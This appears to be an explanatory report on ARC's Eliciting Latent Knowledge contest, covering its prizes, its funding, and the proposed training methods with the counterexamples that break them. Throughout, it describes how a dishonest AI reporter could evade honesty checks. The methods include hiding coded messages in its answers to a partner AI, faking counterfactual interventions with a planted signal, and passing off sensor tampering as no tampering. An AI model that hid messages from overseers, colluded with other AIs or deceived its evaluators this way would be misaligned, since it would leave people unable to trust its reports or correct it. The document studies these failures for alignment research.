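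ARC allowed proposals that penalized behavior but said it would hold them to a higher bar. It thought it was most likely to be surprised by a method that reliably made gaming the training objective too computationally hard for a reporter. Such a method would probably use the AI to help compute the objective, for instance through consistency checks or by assisting the human judges.

ARC told entrants who proposed a regularizer to have in mind at least one concrete case with all nine features, and to confirm that their regularizer favored the direct translator in that case. It also warned them about a general strategy for the breaker, which it called "you get what you train for". Whatever loss function an entrant proposes, the breaker can imagine a model that chooses its answers to minimize that loss. The entrant then has to explain why training would not produce such a model, or why the method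 would work even if it did.

### The awards

ARC judged the entries it received before 14 January separately. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers 30 proposals from 25 people and announces $70,000 in awards. Sam Marks won $20,000. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Scott Viteri, Jacob Hilton and an anonymous entrant called P won $10,000 each. Maria Shakhova won $5,000, and Hilton shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel.

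ARC says this money went to eight people, but the list contains only seven. The total is eight if Hilton is counted twice or if Karnofsky is included. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but his seat on the board made him ineligible.

At the end of the contest, the Alignment Research Center reported these totals:

| Result | Number | Amount each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prize | 32 | $5,000 to $20,000 | $250,000 |
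| Honourable mention | 24 | $1,000 | $24,000 |
| No award | 141 | $0 | $0 |
| All proposals | 197 | | $274,000 |

If each award went to one proposal, ARC paid for 56 of the 197 proposals, or about 28%. The 32 full prizes averaged about $7,800, much closer to the minimum than to the $50,000 maximum, and nobody won more than $20,000. The retroactive prizes of $2,000 and $3,000 seem to be separate from these 56 awards, since the amounts match neither kind.

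The ELK contest was large for the field at the time. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano had run an earlier AI Alignment Prize that drew just over 40 entries and paid its six winners $15,000 in total (*From Announcement*). The ELK contest drew nearly five times as many entries and paid out about 18 times as much.

### How ARC judged

The published rules had no award below $5,000, so the $1,000 honourable mention was an addition. Whether an entry received a prize or an honourable mention usually depended on the counterexample that broke it. Entries won prizes if ARC had to assume something substantially more pessimistic about the world to break them. Honourable mentions went to the best of the entries that ARC could break with a counterexample already on its list, or with an assumption it considered too ordinary to count as new.

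Awards therefore depended heavily on what ARC regarded as a substantial assumption. Many entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help another AI. Such a reporter can cheat by hiding messages to that AI in its choice of words. ARC thought this trick was essentially always available, so it gave only an honourable mention to proposals that the trick could defeat. It gave prizes to versions that prevented the trick, because it could defeat them only by assuming that the reporter had some subtler way to hide messages. A prize was worth at least $4,000 more than an honourable mention.

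Some proposals that limited which parts of the predictor a reporter could read were harder to judge. The counterexample that defeated them was technically new but had the same structure as one already on the list, and ARC admitted that it was a little ambiguous whether they deserved a prize. It mostly avoided the question because most of these proposals had other ingredients that took a more complicated counterexample to break. An extra ingredient could therefore turn a doubtful entry into a winning one, which is the weakness of the bar for prizes.

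ARC said that it had made many fuzzy judgment calls, that its standards had been slightly inconsistent between the first and second halves of the contest, and that it had no doubt made plenty of mistakes. It apologised for the mistakes but did not plan to correct them, because it lacked the time. It also warned that a proposal's failure to win did not consistently reflect its value.

ARC did not say which half of the contest it judged more strictly. The seven awards in the first round averaged $10,000, compared with $7,800 for all 32 prizes. Stricter judging in the second half could explain the difference, but so could a stronger group of early entrants. Outsiders cannot easily check, because ARC published summaries of the main types of proposals, covering about 90% of the submissions, and left it to entrants to publish their own work.

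The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches that ARC had also considered, at least at a high level, and it said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. This helps explain why nobody won the $50,000 prize, which required an idea new to ARC. The convergence may mean that there are few natural approaches to the problem and that ARC had already found most of them, but this evidence is weakened by the fact that the entrants all started from ARC's report, with its vault, its two reporters and its worked examples of builder's moves.

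### Who paid

ARC's announcements do not name a sponsor for the prizes. Its tax return for 2022, which Intellispect republishes, lists the contest as a program but does not name a donor for it. The return shows grants of $183,000 to individuals in the United States, $74,000 to foreign recipients and $5,000 to domestic organizations. These total $262,000, about 18% of ARC's expenses that year. Most of this was presumably prize money, but the grants total $12,000 less than the prizes ARC announced, and the return does not explain the difference.

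ARC probably paid the prizes out of its general funds. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $265,000 to ARC, which is close to the cost of the prizes, but the grant was for general support rather than for the contest. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds grants Open Philanthropy recommends, dates it to March 2022, after the contest had closed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* list a much larger gift of $2,179,000 from the investor Jaan Tallinn, also for general support, in a funding round later that year.

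The Long-Term Future Fund gave money specifically for a week-long retreat for the contest's winners. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on the fund's grants, gives two figures for this grant, $72,000 in its list of highlights and $54,543 in the longer description. The $17,457 difference equals the amount that ARC's tax return shows as still restricted by donors at the end of 2022, so the fund probably paid $72,000, of which ARC had spent $54,543 by then.

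## Contest proposals that judged the reporter by its answers

ARC had told entrants that a successful method would probably need to look inside the model, but the most common winning idea was to select a reporter mainly by its answers. These methods keep the usual training on questions people can label and add a reward for some property that honest answers should have and a human simulator's answers should lack. Training still minimizes *L* + *λR*, where *L* is the error on the labelled questions, but *R* now depends on the reporter's answers rather than on how it computes them.

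Nobody can label the cases that matter most, so the builder has to reward a measurable proxy for honesty. The breaker then looks for an easier way to earn that reward than answering honestly.

### Answers that vary with the predictor's state

Two cases can have the same actions and the same footage of the diamond on its pedestal, but the footage is genuine in one and comes from a hacked camera in the other. The human simulator gives the same answer in both, while the direct translator's answer changes.

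Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The reward could depend on how hard the answers are to predict, or on how much they change when the predictor's internal state changes. An ordinary human simulator would score badly on both measures whenever different events produce the same footage.

But a reporter can vary its answers without being honest, by using the predictor's state *z* as the seed for a random-number generator. A person watching the footage thinks several worlds are possible and gives each a probability. The reporter samples one of these worlds according to these probabilities, with *z* determining which one, and answers as though it were the real world. In symbols, it draws *h* from P_human(*h* | *v*₁, *a*, *v*₂) instead of reporting the most probable *h*.

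Suppose people who see the footage would put the chance of tampering at 20%. The ordinary simulator always reports no tampering. The seeded simulator reports tampering in about a fifth of such cases, but not necessarily the ones where it occurred. It still does well on the labelled questions because people are confident about those, so nearly every world it could pick gives the same answer.

Using a seed takes little extra computation, so if the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, a seeded human simulator is too. The Alignment Research Center had already listed this counterexample, so the best proposals of this type received only honourable mentions. The announcement does not name the people who submitted them.

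### Answers that help a second AI

Random answers vary, but they are hard to use. Many entrants therefore added a second AI that has to do a task using the reporter's answers. The direct translator seems to convey information in a simple and useful form, so they hoped it would help the second AI more than a human simulator could.

In the commonest version, the task is to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers that its internal units compute. Training proceeds roughly as follows:

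1. The predictor processes a case and reaches an internal state *z*.
2. The reporter reads *z* and answers questions about the case.
3. The second AI uses the answers to guess *z*.
4. Training rewards the second AI for a good guess, and rewards the reporter for having made that guess possible.

In this version, *R* is the second AI's error. Suppose the footage shows a diamond but the predictor's activations represent a thief behind a screen. An answer that mentions the screen should help the second AI guess those activations, while "the diamond is safe" should lead it towards the wrong ones.

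Some entrants chose other tasks, such as predicting future observations, tampering with the sensors, or defending them. The proposals also differed in how much the second AI could ask the reporter. It might get only a few answers, or ask freely until it had an almost complete picture of the situation in human terms.

The Alignment Research Center thought the idea was most plausible if the second AI had limited computing power. A seeded simulator's answers depend on *z*, so in principle they contain information about it. But that information may be extremely hard to recover, just as it is hard to work out the seed of a good random-number generator from its output. A limited second AI would then get little from the simulator's answers, so the honest reporter could earn the larger reward.

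A predictor could also serve as its own second AI. The builder would force part of its computation to pass through the reporter's answers, so the forecasts would get worse if the reporter left out information the predictor had. But this can violate ARC's requirement that the honest system predict about as well as an ordinary one. If human concepts can't express everything the forecast depends on, even a perfectly honest reporter will make the predictor worse.

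ARC's list of winners groups people by the idea they proposed, and 16 of its 29 entries are for judging the reporter by how useful its answers are to a second AI. One of the 16 is the team of Ramana Kumar, Victoria Krakovna and Vikrant Varma. The others are Hoagy Cunningham, Gary Dunkerley, Gabor Fuisz, Curtis Huebner, Holden Karnofsky (who could not take the money), Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, James Lucassen, John Maxwell, Edmund Mills, James Payor, Mary Phuong, Andreas Robinson, Stefan Schouten, Carl Shulman and Simon Skade. The list does not give individual prize amounts.

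### Messages hidden in the answers

The reporter can help the second AI without describing the world honestly, by hiding coded messages in answers that look innocent, which is called steganography. Because training rewards both for the same success, it can lead them to share a code that no human knows about.

The simplest place to hide a code is in the wording. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "On the pedestal is the diamond" mean the same thing to a person, but the second AI could read one as a 0 and the other as a 1. An answer with ten such choices could carry any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, messages without changing its meaning.

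Limiting the reporter to "yes" and "no" closes this channel but leaves another. The predictor's state settles many questions that people cannot answer. Nobody can mark the reporter wrong on these, so it can answer them in whatever pattern the code requires.

A calculation shows why the code can beat honesty. Suppose the second AI asks 20 yes/no questions, and the true answer to each is predictable with 90% confidence. An honest answer usually only confirms what the second AI would have guessed, so it conveys less than one full bit of information. If the questions are independent, the average for each is

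−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Twenty honest answers therefore carry about 9.4 bits on average. A reporter that ignores the truth can use "yes" and "no" equally often and send up to 20 bits, enough to pick out one of more than a million messages. Honest answers can carry that much only if every true answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

The code also lets the reporter use those 20 bits for whatever helps most with the task. If the task is to guess activations, "yes" to the seventh question might simply mean that a certain activation is above zero. The honest reporter has to use them to answer the questions asked, even if the answers do little to help the second AI.

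Limiting the second AI's computing power does not prevent this. A seeded simulator's answers are hard to decode because they were not designed to be decoded, but a simple code takes almost no computation to read. The Alignment Research Center gave at most an honourable mention to an entry that such a code could defeat.

### Fixes and a harder code

The winning entries made codes harder to use. Many limited what an answer could contain besides its meaning, either by removing differences in wording or by asking questions with only a few possible answers. Many also required the answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter could not make up each one separately.

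Requiring the answers to be consistent can greatly reduce a code's capacity. Suppose the 20 questions are whether the diamond is in the vault at each of 20 successive minutes, and a stolen diamond never comes back. Consistent answers must then be a run of "yes" followed by a run of "no", where either run may be empty. This leaves 21 possible patterns instead of about a million, so the most a code can carry falls from 20 bits to about 4.4.

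The reporter also has to find a whole story that people would consider plausible and that contains the message. One crude method is to keep drawing plausible worlds at random until one fits. A 20-bit message would take about a million draws on average, and each draw may require a lot of inference in the human net. The direct translator might well need less computation than that.

In ARC's harder counterexample, the reporter can find a suitable story with little computation. ARC gives the example of events on the dark side of the moon, which have no connection to the vault, so the reporter can describe them in any way without contradicting its other answers. With 20 such unconnected details, it can set each one to match one bit of the message without having to search.

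A builder can fix this extreme case by leaving out obviously irrelevant questions. But footage always leaves some questions about the vault open too, especially if people think someone might have tampered with the camera. The same pictures then fit many accounts of who entered, what they touched and when they left. In the example with 20 questions, the footage might be compatible with a theft at any minute, and the reporter could choose the minute to suit its message.

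These open details may include whether anyone tampered at all, which is the question the owner most needs answered honestly. In that case, the reporter would report or deny tampering depending on what the code required at the time.

A builder could try training several pairs of reporters and second AIs, regularly swapping the partners. A private code would fail with a new partner, while ordinary language would still work. However, if the reporters keep rotating through the same group of partners, the whole group could gradually settle on a shared code. Swapping might slow the development of codes, but it doesn't guarantee that the reporters will answer honestly.

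ARC conceded that hiding messages in the choice of a plausible world might not be computationally feasible. It could describe cases in which it would be, which is all the breaker needs, but these cases require an extra assumption, and that is why the entries won prizes. The counterexample is therefore weaker evidence against the idea than the simple codes are. It shows that the reward can favor a dishonest reporter, but not how often networks would contain free details that a reporter could exploit with so little computation.

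### A human-style reasoner as a subroutine

In another proposal, the predictor can offload some of its work to a helper that the Alignment Research Center calls a human-inference-engine. The helper reasons in human terms by doing inference in the human net, possibly much better than any person could.

The predictor runs for a while and reaches a state *S*. The reporter translates *S* into a state *S′* of the human net, and the engine computes what follows from *S′*. The reporter translates the result back into the predictor's terms, and the predictor combines it with *S* and finishes its forecast.

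The hope is that only honest translation will save the predictor any work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecast takes 1,000 units of computation and the engine supplies another 200 that don't count toward that total. A human simulator must already do human-style inference to produce *S′*, so the engine repeats reasoning the system has already done and saves no computation. A direct translator can pass on the facts and let the engine work out, for example, what a robber will do next. If that saves 50 units, training that rewards efficient prediction should favor the translator.

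But the predictor can use the engine for unrelated calculations by giving it a false description. Suppose the predictor needs the result of a calculation *C* that has nothing to do with robbers or diamonds. The reporter could describe a room with a computer in the corner running *C*, and add that everything that happens next depends on the computer's output. The engine has to carry out *C* itself to predict what happens in this imaginary room, and the predictor then reads off the result.

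If the engine spends nearly all its effort on *C*, this saves almost the full 200 units, compared with 50 for an honest description. The states that pass through the human net would then have almost no connection to the real vault. Correct labels could discourage such inventions in cases people understand, but they don't directly protect against them in cases where people cannot tell what is happening.

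ARC does not say how it graded this idea or list a winner for it. *Prizes for ELK proposals* had not included the false computer among its published counterexamples, so a proposal that required this counterexample would seem to qualify for a prize.

### Better judges and harder training cases

ARC's results also cover several smaller ideas, without giving a separate grade or naming a winner for each. Some try to improve the judgments or cases that the reporter learns from.

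One proposal is to extrapolate from a series of increasingly careful evaluators. *H*(*n*) is the judgment of the *n*th evaluator, and the proposal assumes that these judgments are correct once *n* is large enough. The builder trains a reporter on *H*(1) to *H*(*N*) and hopes that it will continue the series until its answers are correct. The Alignment Research Center objects that training could instead produce a reporter that simulates some later evaluator *H*(*M*), which is better than any in the training data but still misses some kinds of tampering.

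Labelling each judgment with its evaluator's number does not solve this. Someone could then ask for the verdict of evaluator number one million, whom the project could never have produced. A model that had learned how the data came about might treat the number as a typing error and answer accordingly.

Another idea is to train in a simulated world, where the builder knows exactly where the diamond is and can label every case. The builder could not rely on simulations alone, because the predictor would probably forecast the real world worse than its competitors. If training also includes real-world data, the reporter might translate honestly in the simulations but answer as a human would on real cases. Simulations varied and realistic enough to rule this out are far too hard to build today. A neural network might learn to generate them, but finding out what was happening inside them would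 then be another ELK problem.

Masking hides random parts of the input from the reporter. The hidden part might contain the clue a person would need to understand what is going on, so a human simulator would have to guess how the person would respond. ARC's counterexample is a simulator that makes the best possible guess. It can also use the fact that people label only the cases they feel sure about, so it only has to match confident answers.

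### Helpful to people, or in agreement

A builder could also replace the second AI with a person, and reward the reporter for answers that help the person predict the rest of the video. This reward favors the human simulator. Suppose a thief has already taken the diamond, but the camera will keep showing it. Someone who hears that the diamond is gone might predict an empty pedestal and be wrong, while someone who hears that it is safe will predict the footage correctly.

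The human simulator works from the predicted video, so it can choose the account that makes this video least surprising to a person. Doing this for all future footage takes more computation, which a builder might try to exploit. But the Alignment Research Center points out that this brings back the case of the careful robber, where the predictor can work out that the tampering will succeed before it works out what is true.

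Other entrants suggested training many reporters, with different data or random starting points, and keeping those that agree. Agreement helps only if the group includes direct translators, which answer honestly. If 90 out of 100 reporters are human simulators, they will mostly agree with each other, and the selection will discard the ten honest ones. ARC thought that getting even one direct translator into such a group would achieve most of what it wanted.

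Many proposals used AI assistants to help people label harder cases, or used debates between AIs to expose misleading answers. ARC replied, as in its 2021 report, that the human simulator it fears already includes this help. Such a reporter might be too slow or complex for training to favor, or it might even be right about everything. ARC asked for a new argument that one of these was true, and that the extra time or complexity would matter on the training data.

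### More sensors

Because the problem involved a camera, adding sensors or making them harder to tamper with was a natural idea. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* had already discussed several versions. It acknowledges that some might work in practice and claims only that each could fail.

The owner could leave some sensors out of what the predictor is asked to forecast, and show their readings only to the people who label the data. A better human simulator would predict those readings too, and answer like a person who had seen them all. The AI might notice the extra sensors directly, or infer where they are from the owner's past behavior.

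The owner could go further and ask what sensors that were never installed would have shown. But the model can learn to answer such questions only from sensors that exist. When it gets a description of one that doesn't, it might predict what data usually follows when somebody enters a false description, rather than what that sensor would have shown.

The owner can also look for tampering by running an experiment afterwards. But the AI could propose an experiment that creates convincing evidence of a problem where there was none. To guard against this, the owner might count only the problems that a short experiment can expose, on the theory that revealing existing tampering takes fewer steps than creating it.

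A numerical example adapted from the Alignment Research Center shows how this rule could fail. Suppose an AI tampers for 10*N* + 100 steps and leaves a mess that takes *N* steps to undo, which exposes the tampering. If *N* is 10, the AI tampers for 200 steps, and exposing it takes 10. If *N* is 300, the AI tampers for 3,100 steps, and exposing it takes 300. The AI would need only 200 steps to fake a problem in an untouched room, so this more thorough tampering would look like no tampering.

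The last version looks for plans that are nearly identical to visible tampering. If changing one action in a plan would make the camera show something impossible, people could suspect the original plan without understanding how it works. But an AI might begin by installing a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a fixed list. Changing any one of them would then stop the tampering, so there would be no visible version to compare with the hidden one.

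## Contest proposals that constrained how the reporter works inside

In the remaining proposals, entrants tried to penalize the human simulator but not the direct translator by exploiting differences in how the two reach their answers. The breaker usually tries to defeat such a penalty by imagining a predictor that stores its knowledge in an inconvenient form.

### Continuity

The Alignment Research Center lists only one winner, Sam Marks, for proposing that the reporter be continuous, meaning that a small change in the world should not cause a large change in the reporter's answers.

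Suppose a robber steals the diamond while raising a screen in front of the camera. The screen plays a movie of the room with the diamond still in it. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. People will notice if any frame shows the screen partway up. If the camera records a frame every three milliseconds, it must catch the ninth attempt, which takes about four milliseconds. The tenth takes about two, so the whole movement can fit between two frames.

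The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same theft, and the direct translator describes them in almost the same way. The human simulator reports that the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts but on its pedestal in the tenth.

The simulator's answer jumps because the simulator works backwards from the footage to the world, and the inverse of a continuous function can be discontinuous. For example, the point (cos *t*, sin *t*) moves smoothly around a circle as *t* increases from 0 up to, but not including, 2π. But two neighbouring points on either side of (1, 0) have values of *t* near 0 and near 2π, so the inverse, which takes the point back to *t*, jumps at (1, 0).

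To turn this into a penalty, a builder has to define when two worlds are close, and the simplest way is to compare the predictor's internal states. The reporter gives answers *r*(*z*) when the predictor is in state *z*. The builder collects pairs of cases whose states *z* and *z′* are close, and sets *R* to the average distance between *r*(*z*) and *r*(*z′*). The questions can be limited to things people expect to change gradually, such as the positions of objects. In the screen example, the simulator gets a large penalty because it reports the diamond in the robber's bag in one attempt and on the pedestal in a nearly identical one.

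The counterexample is a predictor whose state is not continuous in this sense. It might describe the world in sentences, so that inserting the word "not" turns "the robber took the diamond" into its opposite. The two states are very close, but an honest reporter has to give opposite answers. If the robber also tampers with the camera well enough, the footage looks the same in both cases. The human simulator then avoids the penalty by giving the same answer twice, while the translator is penalized for answering correctly.

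A builder could try to make the predictor learn a more continuous representation, for instance by requiring that nearby states lead to similar footage or develop in similar ways. ARC replies that it is unclear whether such a representation always exists. Even if it does, small differences in the world can grow into large ones. A ball rolling towards the top of a hill will roll back if it has slightly too little momentum and go over if it has slightly more, so a few seconds later its positions in the two cases are far apart. A predictor that represented both cases accurately would violate the builder's requirement.

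ARC knew of no definition of continuity that avoids these problems, or that at least makes the translator more continuous than the simulator. The penalty might still help with a predictor that stores positions as numbers, but its builder would have to know that the predictor worked that way.

### Limits on what the reporter reads

The 2021 report had already proposed penalizing a reporter for reading "downstream" parts of the predictor, such as the finished forecast. Bryan Chen, Jacob Hilton, Holden Karnofsky, Thane Ruthenis, Maria Shakhova and Kevin Wang proposed other limits on which of the predictor's activations a reporter may use. The Alignment Research Center describes four such limits:

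- charging the reporter for each variable it reads;
- training a "reconstructor" to predict parts of the footage from the same activations the reporter reads, and penalizing the reporter if the reconstructor succeeds;
- designing the reporter so that it has to do much of its computation after seeing only a small part of the predictor;
- giving each of many reporters a random subset of the activations, in the hope that some of them answer honestly.

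Many entries blended several of these. They fail in different ways depending on who or what chooses the activations.

If the reporter can choose which activations to read in each case, the counterexample is much the same as the careful robber from the 2021 report. A single activation might record that the camera will show a diamond forever, which is enough to predict what people will believe. Checking whether the diamond is really there might require tracking the robber through thousands of other activations. In cases like this, reading less makes the reporter dishonest. The reconstructor doesn't prevent this, because an activation can show that people will be satisfied without revealing much about the footage.

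A builder can prevent this kind of switching by assigning each question a small, fixed set of activations. This would suit a predictor that simulates the world region by region, because the reporter could use a region's activations over a given period to answer questions about what happened there then.

But a predictor may not store its facts in the same places every time. Suppose it keeps a list of claims in an internal language and adds each claim as it comes up. The diamond's location might be item 12 in one case and item 4,071 in another, depending on which claims the predictor added first. No small fixed set of items would then always contain the answer. The builder would have to let the reporter search for the right item, which brings back the problem of the careful robber.

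Random subsets of activations avoid both problems if some subset contains enough information for an honest answer but too little for a simulated one. In ARC's counterexample, the simulator needs far fewer activations than the translator, so almost any subset large enough for the translator is also large enough for the simulator.

To illustrate the odds with invented numbers, suppose the translator needs 10 billion particular activations and the simulator needs 1,000 others. The builder drops each activation independently with probability *q*. The chance of keeping everything the translator needs is about e^(−10¹⁰*q*), and the chance of dropping something the simulator needs is about 1,000*q*. The chance of both is highest when *q* is one in 10 billion, where it is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁸. Even at that setting, the builder would have to train about 27 million reporters to expect one that can translate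 but cannot simulate.

Dropping activations in correlated groups might improve these odds, but ARC thought that cleverer patterns would remain vulnerable to the same kind of counterexample.

The predictor that stores its knowledge in sentences is a counterexample to both Marks's penalty and the fixed sets. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's forum post objected to requiring that a method work for every possible model. Training data alone never determines which model one gets, the commenter argued, so a solution has to rely on some structure in the model, and that requirement leaves no structure to rely on. The objection is persuasive here because fixed sets would be a reasonable method for a predictor known to keep each kind of fact in one place. Mark Xu had written that ARC was unlikely to relax the problem until it found a counterexample that looked like a fundamental reason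 why no solution could exist. He put the chance of a full worst-case solution at "maybe 1/3rd".

### Compressing the predictor's state

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately the anonymous entrant P, proposed having another model discard information before the reporter sees it. This compressor reduces the predictor's full state to a shorter one, *Z*, that must still be enough to answer a large set of questions, *S*. Training either makes *Z* as small as possible or penalizes the compressor if another AI can reconstruct the footage from *Z*.

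Ideally, *Z* would still show what happened but not what people will think happened. Suppose *Z* records that a robber took the diamond behind a screen, but not whether the screen's edge will be briefly visible. A reporter that reads *Z* cannot predict whether people will notice the theft. If it based its answers on a guess about their beliefs, it could contradict their labels, so answering honestly is safer.

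The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a compressor that simulates the human itself, before the information is lost. It uses the full state to compute which worlds a person would consider possible after seeing the footage. It treats worlds that give the same answers to *S* as identical, then encodes the remaining ones as briefly as possible.

Suppose *S* contains 20 yes/no questions. Writing out the answers separately takes 20 bits. If a person who saw the footage would consider only eight combinations of answers possible, all equally likely, three bits are enough to pick one. The code reveals nothing about the footage beyond what follows from the answers, so it also passes the reconstruction test. But if good tampering has fooled the person, all eight combinations may be wrong, and *Z* then contains no information about the true answers. A compressor that left the translation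 to the reporter would have to keep more information, because much of the predictor's state means nothing to people.

ARC said it was unsure about this counterexample. The simplest version has to list every possible world, and a human net with only 100 yes/no nodes has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of values. No feasible compressor could do that, so the outcome depends on which shortcut comes closest to the ideal code, and direct translation might be the best one. ARC knew of settings where other tricks approximate the code with little computation, but it called relying on them "an additional further pessimistic assumption". It also said that compression does seem to make things harder for a bad reporter.

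In practice, ARC expected the best compressor to use something like direct translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others. That would be better than a pure simulator, but it would help the vault's owner only if the compressor didn't use imitation to answer questions about tampering.

### Causal interventions

Abram Demski was the only winner in the category for using the reporter to define causal interventions, which change one fact and its consequences but nothing else. Demski's account, *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), starts from the philosophical question of what makes a belief correspond to the world.

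One possible answer is that a model represents a hurricane if changes spread through the model as they would through the hurricane. In a weather simulation, changing the air pressure in one place has roughly the same chain of effects as in a real storm. That suggests searching the predictor for computations that respond to changes the way people expect diamonds and robbers to respond. Demski explains that this search fails because a predictor also infers past events from present evidence, and when it does, the order of its computation no longer matches the order of causes in the world.

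The prize-winning proposal therefore translates first and checks cause and effect afterwards:

1. The builder picks a case, and a person questions the reporter about it.
2. The person, or a random procedure, chooses a counterfactual of the form "what if the answer to question *Q* had been *A*?"
3. The procedure finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer *A* to *Q*.
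4. The predictor recomputes everything downstream of that change.
5. The reporter answers other questions from the new state.
6. The person judges whether those answers are plausible, and training penalizes the reporter if they are not.

In Demski's version, nobody tells the reporter which counterfactual it is in, and it has to answer each question separately by examining the predictor. It therefore can't simply repeat a story that fits the person's request.

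Suppose the diamond is safe in the original case, and the person asks what would have happened if a robber had taken it at minute 3. With a direct translator, the smallest change alters the predictor's variables for where the diamond is at minute 3. When the predictor recomputes what follows, the pedestal is empty at minute 10 and the later footage shows this. An ordinary human simulator bases its answers only on the footage, so the procedure has to alter the footage instead. But the picture at minute 3 does not cause the picture at minute 10, so the later frames still show a diamond after the recomputation, and the simulator's answers have to account for its return.

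People can also be wrong about cause and effect, so *ELK Thought Dump* suggests weighting several human hypotheses by their probability when judging a mismatch with the reporter's account. A reporter whose account fits only the improbable hypotheses is probably bad, even if none of the hypotheses is right.

The Alignment Research Center first objects that step 3 may be hard to define properly. The change is easiest to make if each answer depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables, but the predictor with the list of claims has no such sets. The builder might instead choose the change that alters the fewest activations.

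That choice allows a fake intervention. Suppose the reporter always inspects the same part of the predictor, which ARC calls the "signal". If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the footage. If something has changed the signal, the reporter treats the change as a coded description of a counterfactual and simulates a person who sees the same footage but answers questions about that counterfactual.

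The smallest change that makes this reporter answer that the robber took the diamond is now to write "the robber took the diamond at minute 3" into the signal. This might alter a few dozen activations, whereas a real intervention on the diamond could alter millions, so the procedure selects the note. The reporter's later answers all agree with the note, and they seem plausible because a simulated person made them up. The test never checks what the predictor represents about the room.

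Demski found the same counterexample before ARC announced the results and noticed a possible weakness in it. The bad reporter gets its information about interventions from the same place whatever the question, while a translator would look in different places for different questions. *ELK Thought Dump* leaves open whether a builder could use this difference to repair the proposal.

The builder could add random noise to the predictor's state after each intervention to wipe out any note, but a reporter could spread copies of the note over many activations. The builder could then penalize the reporter for each activation changed, but if a genuine intervention changes millions of them, the penalty would still leave room for a great many copies. Such repairs make the fake harder to produce without ruling it out. ARC did not flag the fake signal as an especially pessimistic assumption. It also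 said that it did not think any available definition of an intervention would work for a predictor without fixed locations.

### A chain of reporters and the Game of Life

Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and the team of Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas proposed starting with a predictor simple enough to translate and working upwards. The builder trains a series of gradually more powerful predictors *M*₁, *M*₂, …, *M*ₙ, with a reporter for each, *R*₁, *R*₂, …, *R*ₙ. Training penalizes the complexity of the difference between *R*ₖ and *R*ₖ₊₁, whereas the 2021 report penalized the complexity of the whole reporter.

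For a very simple predictor, direct translation may be the simplest or fastest way to answer questions, so the first reporter, *R*₁, could well be honest. Each later predictor differs only slightly from the one before. Replacing a translator with a human simulator always takes at least a fixed amount of extra complexity, because the simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. If the steps between predictors are small enough, updating the translator should always take less extra complexity than replacing it. The Alignment Research Center connects this to an optimistic view common among machine-learning researchers, that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest because preserving honesty takes only small updates.

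The argument works only if the predictors change gradually and their translators can change gradually with them. ARC's counterexample uses the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that ARC had already used in its 2021 report to show how complex a translation can become. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and a live cell survives only if it has two or three. Some patterns behave like objects. A glider, for example, is a group of five live cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, shifted one square diagonally.

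A predictor can forecast this world in two quite different ways, which ARC calls modes. It can update every cell, or it can track gliders and other objects and apply rules about how they move and collide. There may be no useful halfway point. ARC later used the same world in *Finding gliders in the game of life*, where it argued that identifying a glider among cells is a simpler version of identifying a strawberry within a model of quantum field theory.

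Suppose the early predictors in the chain track gliders, and a later one begins to compute cells as well. The predictor itself can make this change smoothly by averaging the two forecasts:

forecast = (1 − *w*) × glider forecast + *w* × cell forecast.

The weight *w* can start at 0 and rise as slowly as the builder likes. But as soon as *w* is above 0, a complete translator has to cover the cells too, and it needs the whole definition of every human concept in terms of cells. The complexity of that definition does not depend on *w*. With invented numbers, the choices along the chain might look like this:

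| Change in the predictor | Cost of continuing to translate | Cost of simulating a human instead | What training favors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It tracks gliders slightly better | 5 | 200 | Direct translation |
| It begins to use cells, with *w* = 0.01 | 1,000 | 200 | Human simulation for the cells |
| *w* rises from 0.01 to 0.02 | 0 | 0 | No change |

The second row breaks the chain. The reporter still translates what the predictor represents as gliders, but it answers as a human would when the knowledge is in the cells. As *w* rises, more of the predictor's knowledge moves into the cells, which the reporter does not translate. Making the steps smaller doesn't help, because the full penalty of 1,000 applies at whichever step introduces the cells.

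A builder could hope that the predictor would do some of the translating between gliders and cells for its own use. It might use gliders for most of the grid and switch to cells for an important region, which requires knowing which cells make up a glider. The reporter could then reuse that translation. ARC answers with a further assumption, which it thought easy to make. In the cases it worries about, translating is more complex than modeling the grid with either gliders or cells alone, so the predictor may improve its forecasts more by using the same complexity to model cells, until they replace the gliders altogether.

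A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's forum post suggested a variation in which a model learns to map each predictor's activations to those of the one before it, from *M*ₙ to *M*ₙ₋₁ and so on down to *M*₁, where a single reporter would translate into human terms. The bad outcome at each link would be a simulator of the previous predictor, which is only slightly less capable than the current one, so its mistakes should be smaller than a human's. The commenter recognized that a link could still break if a little extra complexity suddenly let the predictor do much more. A new mode could cause this kind of jump.

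### Looking for a model of the human

Some entrants tried to detect a human simulator by looking for a model of human reasoning inside the reporter. A builder could train another model to predict human behavior from the reporter's activations, and penalize the reporter if the predictions are accurate. The builder could instead measure how much the reporter has to change before it predicts human behavior accurately, or look for structural similarities between the reporter and a model known to predict people.

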